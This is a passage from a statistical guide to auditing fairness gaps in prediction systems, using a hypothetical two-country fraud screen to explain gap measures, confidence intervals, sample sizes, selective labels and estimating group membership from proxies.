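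*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a broader impossibility result. It treats a fairness criterion as a comparison of some average between two groups, such as the share of accounts flagged. If the groups' data differ at all, some comparison will be unequal, no matter how many others are equal. This holds even when base rates are equal. An auditor who finds the two countries equal on ten measures has therefore not shown that the screen treats them alike in every respect. But the theorem does not show that the remaining difference harms anyone, so it is a better reason to choose measures according to the harm than to add more of them.

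Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that, when base rates differ, even two of the usual requirements are too many for a useful but imperfect score. Equal selection rates and equalized odds are an example. If both countries have the same true and false positive rates, their selection rates differ by

(20% − 10%) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a screen has the same error rates in both countries, it can flag equal shares of accounts only if it flags honest accounts as readily as fraudulent ones. Equal selection also conflicts with calibration, since a calibrated score must average 10 per cent in country A and 20 per cent in country B, matching their fraud rates.

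Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal precision across groups, because the precision of a set of flags is the average score of the people flagged. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a group whose flagged members mostly score 55 will have lower precision than one whose flagged members mostly score 90. For organisations that put precision first, Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, calculate which combinations of precision and false omission rate are possible in each group, keep those possible in both, and pick the most accurate.

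The method was tested on US credit scores, where "yes" means that a borrower will repay. With one threshold for everyone, precision was 91 per cent for white borrowers and 79 per cent for black borrowers, and the false omission rates were 20 and 13 per cent. The method brought precision to 91 per cent in both groups but reduced accuracy from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent. It also raised the false omission rate to 23 per cent in both groups, so a larger share of the people turned down would have repaid. The method also needs to know each person's group and may have to decide some cases by lottery. On COMPAS, the best rule labels every black defendant who scores 5 or more as high risk, but no threshold reproduces its decisions about white defendants. A court would struggle to defend such a rule, and the error rates would still be unequal.

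### Room for smaller gaps

None of these theorems rules out smaller gaps. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, who found that tolerating small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria at once. Chouldechova likewise found that letting precision differ by a few points between black and white defendants made a wide range of error rates possible.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are close or prediction is nearly perfect. For example, if country B's base rate were 11 per cent instead of 20, equal precision and equal true positive rates would require a false positive rate of about 5.6 per cent there, compared with 5 per cent in country A. With the actual base rates, the company has to accept a larger difference in precision between the countries to get false positive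 rates this close. The table shows this trade-off for a screen that catches 80 per cent of frauds in both countries, with precision in country A still at 64 per cent.

| Precision in B | False positive rate in B | Gap from A's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 11.25% | 6.25 points |
| 70% | 8.6% | 3.6 points |
| 75% | 6.7% | 1.7 points |
| 80% | 5.0% | none |

Every row is possible given the base rates, but the current screen cannot achieve the last three. When it catches 80 per cent of frauds in country B, it also flags at least 10 per cent of honest accounts, so its precision there is at most 67 per cent.

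## Measuring the gap and its uncertainty

The fraud screen wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest customers in country B and 5 per cent in country A. Before acting on that gap, the company must decide how to express it and estimate how much of it could be due to chance. As before, the example assumes that the company knows which accounts are fraudulent and which country each belongs to.

Both rates should come from the threshold the company uses. Many face recognition studies instead use a separate threshold for each group, chosen to make the software most accurate for that group. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) discourage this because it makes software look fairer than it would be in use, where the same threshold normally applies to everyone.

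### Difference and ratio

The gap in false positives is 5 percentage points as a difference and 2 as a ratio. A gap can look small by one of these measures and large by the other. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed photographs of faces to eight AI models and asked questions about hiring, law and healthcare. They counted adverse answers, such as judging someone to be ill from a face alone. On healthcare, one model gave adverse answers about 0.1 per cent of the time for Asian faces and 0.9 per cent for Black faces, a difference of 0.8 points but a ratio of 9. Another gave adverse answers 46.2 per cent of the time for women and 58.0 per cent for men, a difference of 11.8 points but a ratio of 1.3.

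The difference shows how many extra people a gap affects, which is 8 in every 1,000 for the first model and 118 for the second. The ratio shows how much more likely the error is for a member of one group. Khazaie and colleagues sensibly report both, but they give no confidence intervals, and the ninefold ratio needs one. The test used 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an adverse option, giving 1,026 answers. An adverse rate of 0.1 per cent is therefore a single answer, and one more adverse answer would have halved the ratio.

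A ratio also depends on whether it compares successes or failures. The screen catches 80 per cent of frauds in country A and 70 per cent in country B, a ratio of 1.14. It misses 20 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B, a ratio of 1.5. The difference is 10 percentage points either way. Anyone who quotes a ratio should say which rate it compares, and the error rate is usually the better choice because errors cause the harm.

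### One number for many groups

Forty countries make 780 pairs, too many to compare one by one, so testers usually boil the table down to a single number. Suppose the company has only four countries, with false positive rates of 5 per cent in A, 10 in B, 2.5 in C and 5 in D. Four summaries are common:

- **Worst over best** is the highest rate divided by the lowest: 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4.
- **Worst over geometric mean** divides the highest rate by the geometric mean, which for four numbers is the fourth root of their product. Here 5 × 10 × 2.5 × 5 = 625, the fourth root is 5, and 10 ÷ 5 = 2.
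- **The Gini coefficient**, better known as a measure of income inequality, is the average difference between two countries divided by twice the ordinary mean. The six pairs differ by 3.75 points on average and the mean rate is 5.625, so the result is 3.75 ÷ 11.25 = 0.33. It is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when only one country has any errors.
- **The average log ratio** takes the base-10 logarithm of each rate divided by the geometric mean, ignores the signs and averages the results. The four values are 0, 0.30, 0.30 and 0, which average 0.15. Since 10 to the power 0.15 is 1.4, a typical country's rate differs from the geometric mean by a factor of about 1.4.

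NIST publishes all four measures for face recognition software, together with the worst rate divided by the ordinary mean. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), uses the difference and the ratio for two groups, and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient for more than two. It covers only biometric recognition, such as matching faces or fingerprints, and does not specify how large a gap is acceptable, but the arithmetic works for any error rate. Definitions of the Gini coefficient vary slightly. NIST describes its column as the mean difference divided by the mean, without the usual halving, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing figures from two sources.

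All four summaries are relative, so dividing every rate in the example by 100 would leave them unchanged, even though the largest difference would shrink from 7.5 points to 0.075. They also give odd results when one country's rate approaches zero, as the table shows.

| | C at 2.5% | C at 0.1% | C at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst over best | 4 | 100 | undefined |
| Worst over geometric mean | 2 | 4.5 | undefined |
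| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average log ratio | 0.15 | 0.67 | undefined |
| Largest difference | 7.5 points | 9.9 points | 10 points |

The screen has improved in country C and is no worse anywhere else, yet every measure has risen. NIST addressed this problem in a 2022 draft report, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. It did not want to rank a program with one near-zero rate and one low rate below a program that was less accurate for both groups. It found no perfect measure, but its leading candidate was the worst rate divided by the geometric mean of the rates. When a single rate is tiny, this ratio rises much less than the worst rate divided by the best.

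When a group's error rate is exactly zero, three of the four summaries require dividing by zero or taking its logarithm. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) still listed this as an open question for the standard's drafters. One remedy is to replace the zero with a small number. *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) used 1.5 divided by the number of people in the group, but the result then depends on the group's size. If country C had no false flags, worst over best would be 53 with 800 honest customers and 6.7 with 100.

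Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) proposed the Gini coefficient in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, partly because it avoids this problem. They had tried two earlier measures on the error rates of 126 face recognition programs. One used ratios and failed when an error rate was zero. The other added up differences, but false match rates are so small that gaps in them hardly affected the result unless they were given at least 99 per cent of the weight.

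Howard and colleagues also warn that merging groups can make the Gini coefficient look better. If countries B and C had equal numbers of honest customers and the company reported them as one region, the region's rate would be 6.25 per cent and the coefficient would fall from 0.33 to 0.08. A summary should therefore come with the full list of groups, their sizes and their rates, which readers also need to see which group is worst off.

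Comparing only two groups can also miss large differences that a summary of all the groups would show. According to Biometric Update, Corsight AI announced in 2022 that its program had equal false match rates for the Black and white groups in NIST's test. But the program's highest false match rate for any group was 20.6 times the geometric mean across all the groups.

### A confidence interval for the gap

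The 11,000 accounts may be every account the company has, but they are only a sample of the customers it will screen in future. Another 800 honest customers in country B might have produced 70 false flags, or 95. The standard error measures this variation:

standard error of the gap = √[*p*A(1 − *p*A) ÷ *n*A + *p*B(1 − *p*B) ÷ *n*B]

Here *p* is the error rate in each country and *n* is the number of people who could have suffered that error. For false positives these are the honest accounts:

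√[0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 9,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 800] = √[0.0000053 + 0.0001125] = 0.0109

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the company repeated the test many times on new customers, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap.

| Gap | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, B minus A | 5 points | 1.09 points | 2.9 to 7.1 points |
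| True positive rate, A minus B | 10 points | 3.48 points | 3.2 to 16.8 points |

Neither interval includes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for either gap. An interval for the ratio of false positive rates can be calculated on the logarithm of the ratio. The company could then report that its screen wrongly flagged 80 of 800 honest accounts in country B and 450 of 9,000 in country A, a gap of 5 points (2.9 to 7.1) and a ratio of 2 (about 1.6 to 2.5). Including the counts lets readers check the other figures. A test against zero doesn't establish whether a gap of 2.9 points would be tolerable. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes testing against an allowable gap instead.

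The smaller group largely determines how precisely the gap can be measured. Country B contributes 96 per cent of the variance in the estimated false positive gap. Adding a million honest accounts in country A would reduce the margin of error only from 2.13 points to 2.08, while adding 800 in country B would reduce it to 1.54. The true positive gap is even less certain because it depends on country B's 200 frauds.

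The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If a country had 200 honest customers and no false flags, the formula would give a margin of zero, implying certainty that the screen never flags an honest customer there. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 0 to 1.9 per cent in that case.

### How many people the test needs

A test that finds no significant gap means little if it was too small to find one. The company should therefore choose the smallest gap it cares about and calculate the sample before it starts. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists, the number of honest accounts needed in country B is

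*n*B = *p*B(1 − *p*B) ÷ [gap² ÷ 7.85 − *p*A(1 − *p*A) ÷ *n*A]

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The results below are for 9,000 honest accounts in country A and a false positive rate of 5 per cent there.

| Rate in B | Gap to detect | Honest accounts needed in B | All accounts needed in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 290 | 360 |
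| 8% | 3 points | 670 | 840 |
| 7% | 2 points | 1,430 | 1,780 |
| 6% | 1 point | 7,560 | 9,450 |

Detecting a gap of 1 point instead of 2 requires more than five times as many accounts from country B. No number of accounts from country B would be enough to detect a gap below about 0.6 points, because country A's rate is not known precisely enough.

With its 800 honest accounts in country B, the company can expect to detect a gap in false positive rates of about 2.7 points. Missed frauds are harder to study because only one in five accounts in country B is fraudulent. The 200 frauds are enough to detect a gap in the rate of missed frauds of about 9.7 points, barely below the observed gap of 10. To detect a gap of 5 points, the company would need about 1,180 frauds in country B, and therefore about 5,900 accounts.

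ISO/IEC requires testers to record the gap size of interest, the target sample, and the risks of a false alarm and a missed gap before they run the test. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and calculates the smallest detectable gap for each trait, such as sex or age. A flag for small size does not mean that the group has passed. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range of gaps too small to detect at a given group size a "no-power zone".

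### The bootstrap and repeated measurements

Measures such as the Gini coefficient have no simple formula for the standard error, so the usual substitute is the bootstrap. The company draws 9,000 accounts at random from the 9,000 honest ones in country A, putting each back before drawing the next, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the 800 in country B, recalculates the measure, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. For the difference between two countries, the bootstrap gives almost the same answer as the formula.

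Both methods go wrong if they treat several measurements of one person as several people. Suppose the honest accounts belong to businesses with ten accounts each. If the screen wrongly flags one of a business's accounts, it is more likely to flag the others. The variance then grows by a factor of

1 + (measurements per person − 1) × correlation between them

With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The interval for the false positive gap widens from 2.9–7.1 percentage points to 1.4–8.6, and country B's 800 accounts provide only as much information as about 290 independent ones.

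The remedy is to resample people instead of measurements, including all of a person's measurements each time that person is drawn. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), an audit of software that detects faked videos, grouped its data by the person shown and had only 70 people. All its intervals for gaps between groups included zero, and it concludes that 70 people are too few to detect gaps of the size that remained.

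The uncertainty in a false match rate for faces is harder to estimate, because each person appears in many comparisons and so the comparisons are not independent. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) recommends either a Wilson interval adjusted for this dependence or special forms of the bootstrap. One of these, the vertex bootstrap, resamples people and keeps the comparisons between the people drawn.

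### Testing many groups at once

When a country has no real gap, a test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the company ran 20 independent tests on such countries, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns of the same problem when an auditor tests many subgroups to find those a model treats unfairly.

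The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each margin becomes 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96, which makes real gaps harder to find. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the auditor flags. *KAISEN* uses it with a limit of 5 per cent. The procedure suits a first search for groups to examine further, where one false alarm does little harm.

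Schuckers and colleagues propose a single margin for all the groups, which is easier to explain to people without statistical training. In each round of the bootstrap, they resample people, recalculate every group's error rate and record the largest change in any group. They set the margin around the overall rate at a high percentile of these changes, here the 97.5th, and flag any group whose rate falls outside it.

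Schuckers and colleagues tried the method on police photographs of 13,160 people, using face recognition software that missed 2.96 per cent of true matches overall. The margin was 0.94 points, so a group with a rate between 2.0 and 3.9 per cent could differ from the overall rate by chance. White people (5.3 per cent) and women (5.7 per cent) fell outside that range, while people aged 17 to 30 (3.5 per cent) fell within it. But the youngest group did stand out when the researchers looked at age alone, using ratios and a less strict confidence level. They advise choosing one approach beforehand, because an analyst who tries several can pick the result they prefer.

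Their simulations also show that precision falls quickly as groups get smaller. With 400 people, ten attempts each and a true error rate of 2.5 per cent, the 95th percentile of the largest change was 1.8 percentage points for three groups and 3.0 for six. For ratios, the corresponding factors were 2.7 and 290. With 1,200 people, the factor for six groups fell to 2.5. Ratios between small groups with few errors are therefore almost useless, even when the differences are still informative.

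### Why the largest gap is never zero

The gap between the highest and lowest rates has a further problem, because chance always pushes it upwards. Suppose the screen's true false positive rate is 10 per cent in every country and each country has 800 honest customers. The observed rates will still vary, with a standard error of 1.06 points, and the company will pick out the highest and the lowest. For roughly bell-shaped variation, statisticians have long known the average distance between those two:

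| Number of groups | Average range, in standard errors | Gap with 800 people per group | Gap with 80 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.7 points | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 3.3 points | 10.3 points |

If the company splits country B's honest customers by sex and age band into ten groups of about 80, it should expect the largest gap in error rates between any two groups to be about 10 percentage points, even if the screen's true error rate is the same for all ten.

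Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe making this mistake in *AgentFairBench*. They gave AI models fictional job applications, loan requests and medical cases, changing only the name to suggest one of six combinations of race and sex. An early draft compared the range of scores across the six groups with the difference between two runs of the same case. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they read as substantial discrimination. But even with no real differences between groups, a range over six is on average 2.25 times as large as a difference between two (2.53 ÷ 1.13 from the table), so almost all of the apparent effect came from comparing six scores with two.

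Their correction compares the observed range across six groups with the range that noise alone would produce across six groups. They estimate that noise by submitting the same cases several times.

They add a randomization test, which needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. For the fraud screen, the company would shuffle the country labels among the honest accounts, recalculate the largest gap and repeat this 10,000 times. If only 1 per cent of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large as the real one, chance would be a poor explanation. In Morla and colleagues' study, each case appeared under all six names, so they shuffled the names within each case and compared the groups' average scores. The test would not have worked with the range within a single case, because shuffling the labels on six scores doesn't change the highest or the lowest.

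The two checks gave conflicting results. In two combinations of model and task, the range exceeded the corrected noise level, but the randomization test found no consistent difference between groups. In four hiring combinations, the test found that names suggesting white men scored consistently lowest, but the difference was too small to push the range above the noise level. An audit of many groups should therefore report both the size of the range and the evidence for a consistent difference.

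Other summaries have the same upward bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found it in all six that they examined, including worst over best and the variance between groups. They propose a simple correction for the variance:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error

In one simulation, a model is right 80 per cent of the time for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The observed accuracies would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance gives an estimate of the variance in true accuracy that is zero on average.

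An ordinary bootstrap does not work for this measure, even with the correction. In 1,000 simulations of that example, its 95 per cent intervals never contained the true value. Each resample varies around the observed rates, which already vary around the true ones, so the noise enters twice. When Lum and colleagues subtracted the noise twice, the intervals contained the true value 99.7 per cent of the time. They then applied the method to a model that predicts income from US census records. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in the true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero. The model may still have treated the groups unequally, since the oldest age group made up only 0.1 per cent of the test data.

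### Borrowing strength for small groups

Suppose the company opens in a fifth country, where it has 20 honest customers and wrongly flags 4 of them. A false positive rate of 20 per cent would be alarming, but with so few customers it could easily be due to chance. Reporting the rate is still better than leaving the country out, because small groups are often the ones a fairness test is meant to protect. Merging the country with others could hide a real problem.

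A compromise is to combine the country's own data with what the company knows from elsewhere. The screen's overall false positive rate in countries A and B is 5.4 per cent. A Bayesian estimate might give this prior knowledge the weight of 100 customers, as if the company had already seen 5.4 false flags among 100 people in the new country:

(4 + 5.4) ÷ (20 + 100) = 7.8 per cent

As the country gains customers, their data come to outweigh the prior. The weight of 100 is a choice, and it should be lower when error rates differ more between countries, because data from other countries are then less informative about a new one. Ferrara uses Bayesian estimates of this general kind for small groups and ordinary tests for large ones.

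Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, borrow information in another way. They start from the overall error rate and adjust it:

group's false positive rate = overall rate × (group's share of people wrongly flagged ÷ group's share of all people without the condition)

For country B this is 5.4 × (15.1 ÷ 8.2), or 10 per cent, the same as before. The gain comes from estimating the two shares with statistical models that use everyone's data instead of counting a few cases. The models can also use records that have no outcomes or predictions, such as records of patients a hospital never scored. If those records don't resemble the test data well, the method gives them less weight.

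Wastvedt and colleagues developed this method for a model that helped a US health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. Their previous analysis had put Asian and American Indian patients into a single "all other races" group, and the new method let them separate the two. In simulations with as few as 100 people, the new method produced an estimate for every group, while an earlier method often could not.

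The method requires the further assumption that, once the other recorded facts about a person are known, their group provides no more information about the outcome. Their simulations suggest that the method tolerates some violation of this assumption. For the fraud screen, though, the assumption would be doubtful if criminals targeted one country for reasons that the company's data do not capture.

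All such methods pull the estimates for unusual groups towards the average. If the true false positive rate in the fifth country is 20 per cent, the estimate of 7.8 per cent understates it by more than half. The company should publish the raw count of 4 in 20 beside the estimate and keep collecting data in that country.

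## Measuring when outcomes or group membership are unknown

The calculations so far require knowing whether each account is really fraudulent and which group its holder belongs to. In deployed systems, one or both are often unknown. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, learns whether a tax return was wrong only if it audits the return, and it does not record taxpayers' race.

### Selective labels

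Suppose the payments company investigates only the accounts that its screen flags. In country B, it learns that 140 of the 220 flagged accounts are fraudulent, which is enough to calculate precision. It learns nothing about the 780 accounts that the screen didn't flag. The company can't calculate the false negative rate or the false positive rate, because both depend on how many of those 780 accounts are fraudulent.

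Statisticians call this problem selective labels. An organisation learns the true outcome only for the people it chose to act on. Lenders and courts instead lack outcomes for the people they act against. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, and a court never finds out whether the defendants it detained would have reoffended.

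Counting every account without a known fraud as honest hides missed fraud. The screen would appear to catch every fraud in both countries, and the 10-point gap in false negative rates would disappear. The false positive rate would change less, because most unflagged accounts really are honest. In country B it would be 80 ÷ 860, or 9.3 per cent, which is close to the true 10. If the company could be sure that at most 15 per cent of country B's unflagged accounts were fraudulent, the false positive rate there would have to lie between 9.3 and 10.8 per cent, but the false negative rate could be anything from 0 to 46 per cent.

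### Checking a random sample

The remedy is to investigate some of the unflagged accounts, picked at random. If the company checks 200 of the 780 in country B, it should find about 15 frauds, which it then scales up:

missed frauds = unflagged accounts × frauds found ÷ accounts checked = 780 × 15 ÷ 200 = 58.5, or about 60

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of missed frauds runs from roughly 35 to 85. The screen caught 140 frauds, so the estimate of 60 missed frauds gives a false negative rate of 30 per cent, with an interval of about 20 to 38 per cent. The false positive rate hardly changes, staying between 9.7 and 10.3 per cent across the interval for missed frauds.

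Country A needs a bigger sample because missed frauds are rarer there, at 200 in 8,750 unflagged accounts. If the company checked 200 accounts, it would find four or five missed frauds, and the interval for the total would run from about 20 to 380. To estimate country A's false negative rate to within about 5 points, the company would have to check about 1,500 accounts.

Checking a larger share of the accounts that scored just below the threshold can save some work, as long as missed frauds are estimated separately for the high-scoring and low-scoring accounts and then added together. Suppose 45 of country B's 60 missed frauds are among the 180 unflagged accounts with the highest scores. Checking 100 of those and 100 of the other 600 would cut the margin of error from 25 frauds to about 20.

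The IRS audits a random sample of this kind every year, sampling some types of return more heavily than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 of these random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit among people who claim a tax credit for low earners. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax would have meant auditing Black claimants less often than others, whereas the IRS audits them more often. Ordinary audits would have been poor evidence for this, because they cover only the returns the existing system picks.

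### The cost and ethics of random checks

Most random checks fall on honest people, who would make up about 185 of the 200 customers checked in country B. How much a check harms them depends on what it involves. The IRS's random audits go through a return almost line by line. Audits in general can strain the poorest taxpayers, whose refunds the agency typically freezes during the audit, and can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. The payments company can do much less harm by using records it already holds and leaving the account open unless it finds evidence of fraud.

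Random checks at least spread the burden evenly. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used risk profiles to look for students who falsely claimed the grant for living away from home. The profiles singled out students with a migration background, and the education minister replaced them with a random sample in which every student was equally likely to be checked, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

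A bank's equivalent of a random check is lending to someone it expects to default. It might accept the losses on a few small loans, but a court could hardly release defendants at random. The alternative is to predict the missing outcomes with a second model and calculate the gap from the predictions, an approach that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explores. This approach assumes that people with similar records have the same chance of the outcome whether or not the system acted on them, which the data cannot confirm. Without some assumption of this sort, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes, nobody can determine a gap that depends on the true outcome. The assumption looks weak for the fraud screen, because the second model would learn from flagged accounts, 64 per cent of which are fraudulent, and then have to predict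 outcomes for unflagged accounts, about 8 per cent of which are fraudulent.

### Late outcomes and fallible reviewers

Some missed frauds come to light without a check because a victim complains, but this takes time. Suppose that after a month victims have reported 90 per cent of the missed frauds in country A and 60 per cent of those in country B. The company would know of 180 missed frauds in A and 36 in B, and the false negative rates would appear to be 18 and 20 per cent instead of 20 and 30. It should count only accounts old enough that reports have nearly stopped, even in the slower country. This can mean waiting years. Nearly all IRS audits finish within six years of filing, and Elzayn, Smith and colleagues mainly used returns for 2014 because audits of later returns were not yet complete.

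The recorded outcome is also often just a reviewer's decision. Google Cloud's *Evaluate model fairness*, guidance for banks that use its money-laundering detection model, suggests counting a customer as a true case if an investigation led the bank to start closing the customer's account. It also warns that a bank may be too quick to report or drop customers from one group, and recommends reviewing past investigations and randomizing some new ones. At DUO, students won one in four of the court cases over reclaimed grants. Students who go to court probably have stronger cases, so the inspectors' overall error rate is probably lower, but students won far too often for the inspectors' findings to be treated as the truth.

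Reviewers who defer to the model make it look more accurate than it is. If investigators wrongly confirmed 20 of the 80 honest accounts that the screen flagged in country B, its measured false positive rate would fall from 10 to 7.7 per cent and its measured precision would rise from 64 to 73 per cent. The company can limit this by mixing flagged and unflagged accounts, hiding the scores, and giving a sample of cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision. Past decisions can also distort the labels that a model learns from, which is a possible cause of the gap in error rates.

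### Finding out who belongs to which group

The company knows where its customers live but not where they were born. In the earlier example, 200 of country B's 800 honest customers were born abroad, and the screen wrongly flagged 25 per cent of those 200 but only 5 per cent of the other 600. To find that 20-point gap, the company needs each customer's birthplace, or some substitute for it.

**Self-report.** Asking people which group they belong to is the most direct method, but few may answer. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that about 6 per cent of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. Those who answered differ measurably from those who did not, so results for them may not apply to other members.

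The company could instead survey a random sample, working hard to get replies, or match its customers with records held elsewhere. A sample with 80 honest customers would include only about 20 people born abroad, with five false flags among them. Records held elsewhere can cover far more people. The first estimates of DUO's bias were based on surnames and assessments. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) reports that later figures on students' migration background from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, showed worse discrimination than those estimates had suggested.

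**Inference from name and address.** The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census tables on surnames and neighbourhoods:

odds of belonging to the group = odds given the surname × (share of the group living in the area ÷ share of everyone else living there)

Suppose 40 per cent of people with a customer's surname were born abroad, and people born abroad are three times as likely as others to live in the customer's postcode. Multiplying the surname odds of 40 to 60 by 3 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent probability that the customer was born abroad. The method assumes that name and address are unrelated within each group, which is often false. It is also hard to use in Europe because, as Osoba and colleagues note, countries there lack a common definition of ethnicity and comparable census tables.

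### How a guess can hide or exaggerate a gap

There are two common ways to use these probabilities. One assigns each person to the likeliest group. The other counts each person towards every group in proportion to the probability:

group's false positive rate = sum of the probabilities for honest people wrongly flagged ÷ sum of the probabilities for all honest people

Suppose the company has only surnames to go on, and they divide country B's honest customers into two sets.

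| | Honest customers | Probability of being born abroad | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames common among immigrants | 200 | 70% | 38 (19%) |
| Other surnames | 600 | 10% | 42 (7%) |

Assigning people to their most likely group gives a gap of 19 − 7 = 12 points. Weighting gives a false positive rate of (0.7 × 38 + 0.1 × 42) ÷ 200 = 15.4 per cent for people born abroad and 8.2 per cent for the others, a gap of 7.2 points. The true gap is 20 points, so both methods miss much of it.

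But a different screen would produce the same table. If the screen reacted only to surnames, treating immigrants and locals with similar surnames alike, the true gap would be 7.2 points. Weighting would then give exactly this gap, and assignment would overstate it. The table doesn't show which kind of screen the company has. Without any assumptions, the true gap could be anything from 40 points against immigrants to 13 points in their favour. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that proxies such as surnames are generally not enough to determine a gap.

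US regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and later studies found that the method tended to overstate disparities. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain how assigning each person to a single group can cause this. In their example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 per cent of people belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor one, where 30 per cent do. The true gap in approvals is 40 points, but assigning everyone to the local majority produces a measured gap of 100 points. In real mortgage data, they found that assignment generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the probability required to assign someone. Weighting tended to understate the gap.

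A third estimate helps to pin the gap down. It divides the difference in flag rates by the difference in probabilities, here (19 − 7) ÷ (0.7 − 0.1) = 20 points. With more than two probabilities, it is the slope of a regression line. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues worked out how far the two estimates are from the truth:

weighted estimate = true gap − average covariance of error and group, given the guess ÷ variance of group

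slope estimate = true gap + average covariance of error and guess, given the group ÷ variance of the guess

The true gap therefore lies between the two estimates if both covariances have the same sign. For the fraud screen, this would hold if immigrants were falsely flagged more often than locals with the same kind of surname, and people with immigrant surnames were falsely flagged more often than others with the same birthplace. The formulas also assume that the probabilities are calibrated.

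Elzayn, Smith and colleagues checked the signs of both covariances on about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose race they could find in voter records, and both were positive. Their two estimates imply that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Bounds that did not rely on these signs could not establish which group the IRS audited more. These estimates measure a gap in selection, but *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to false positive and true positive rates. The method needs a small sample of people whose group is known. The company's survey of 80 customers is probably best used for this, though so few people would give only a rough check. Improving the guess of each person's group is less reliable, because a more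 accurate proxy does not necessarily give a better estimate of the gap, according to evidence cited in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

### Encrypted measurement at LinkedIn

Even a guess at someone's race is sensitive, so a company may not want a file that links such guesses to names. LinkedIn has built a system that measures gaps between groups without such a file. Its responsible AI team holds each US member's identifier and six probabilities, one for each race or ethnicity category. The product team whose model is being tested holds identifiers and test values, such as a 1 for each member the model wrongly flagged and a 0 for everyone else.

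The responsible AI team first combines BISG estimates with members' self-reports. It randomly falsifies about 5 per cent of the self-reports and blurs the most confident probabilities, so that nobody can tell which members answered the survey. The two teams then take the following steps.

1. Each team creates its own encryption keys, which last for one session.
2. The responsible AI team encrypts its identifiers and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
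3. The product team encrypts those identifiers a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
4. The product team encrypts its own identifiers and test values and sends them over.
5. The responsible AI team adds its layer of encryption to the product team's identifiers. The order of the two layers makes no difference, so each member now has the same scrambled identifier in both tables. The team joins the tables and deletes the identifiers.
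6. The responsible AI team decrypts the probabilities, which no longer lead back to anyone. It multiplies the test values by them and adds up the results for each group without decrypting the values, using a form of encryption that allows sums on scrambled numbers. It then multiplies each group's two totals, the top and bottom of the fraction, by the same secret random number.
7. The product team decrypts the totals and divides one by the other. The random number cancels out, leaving the group's average.

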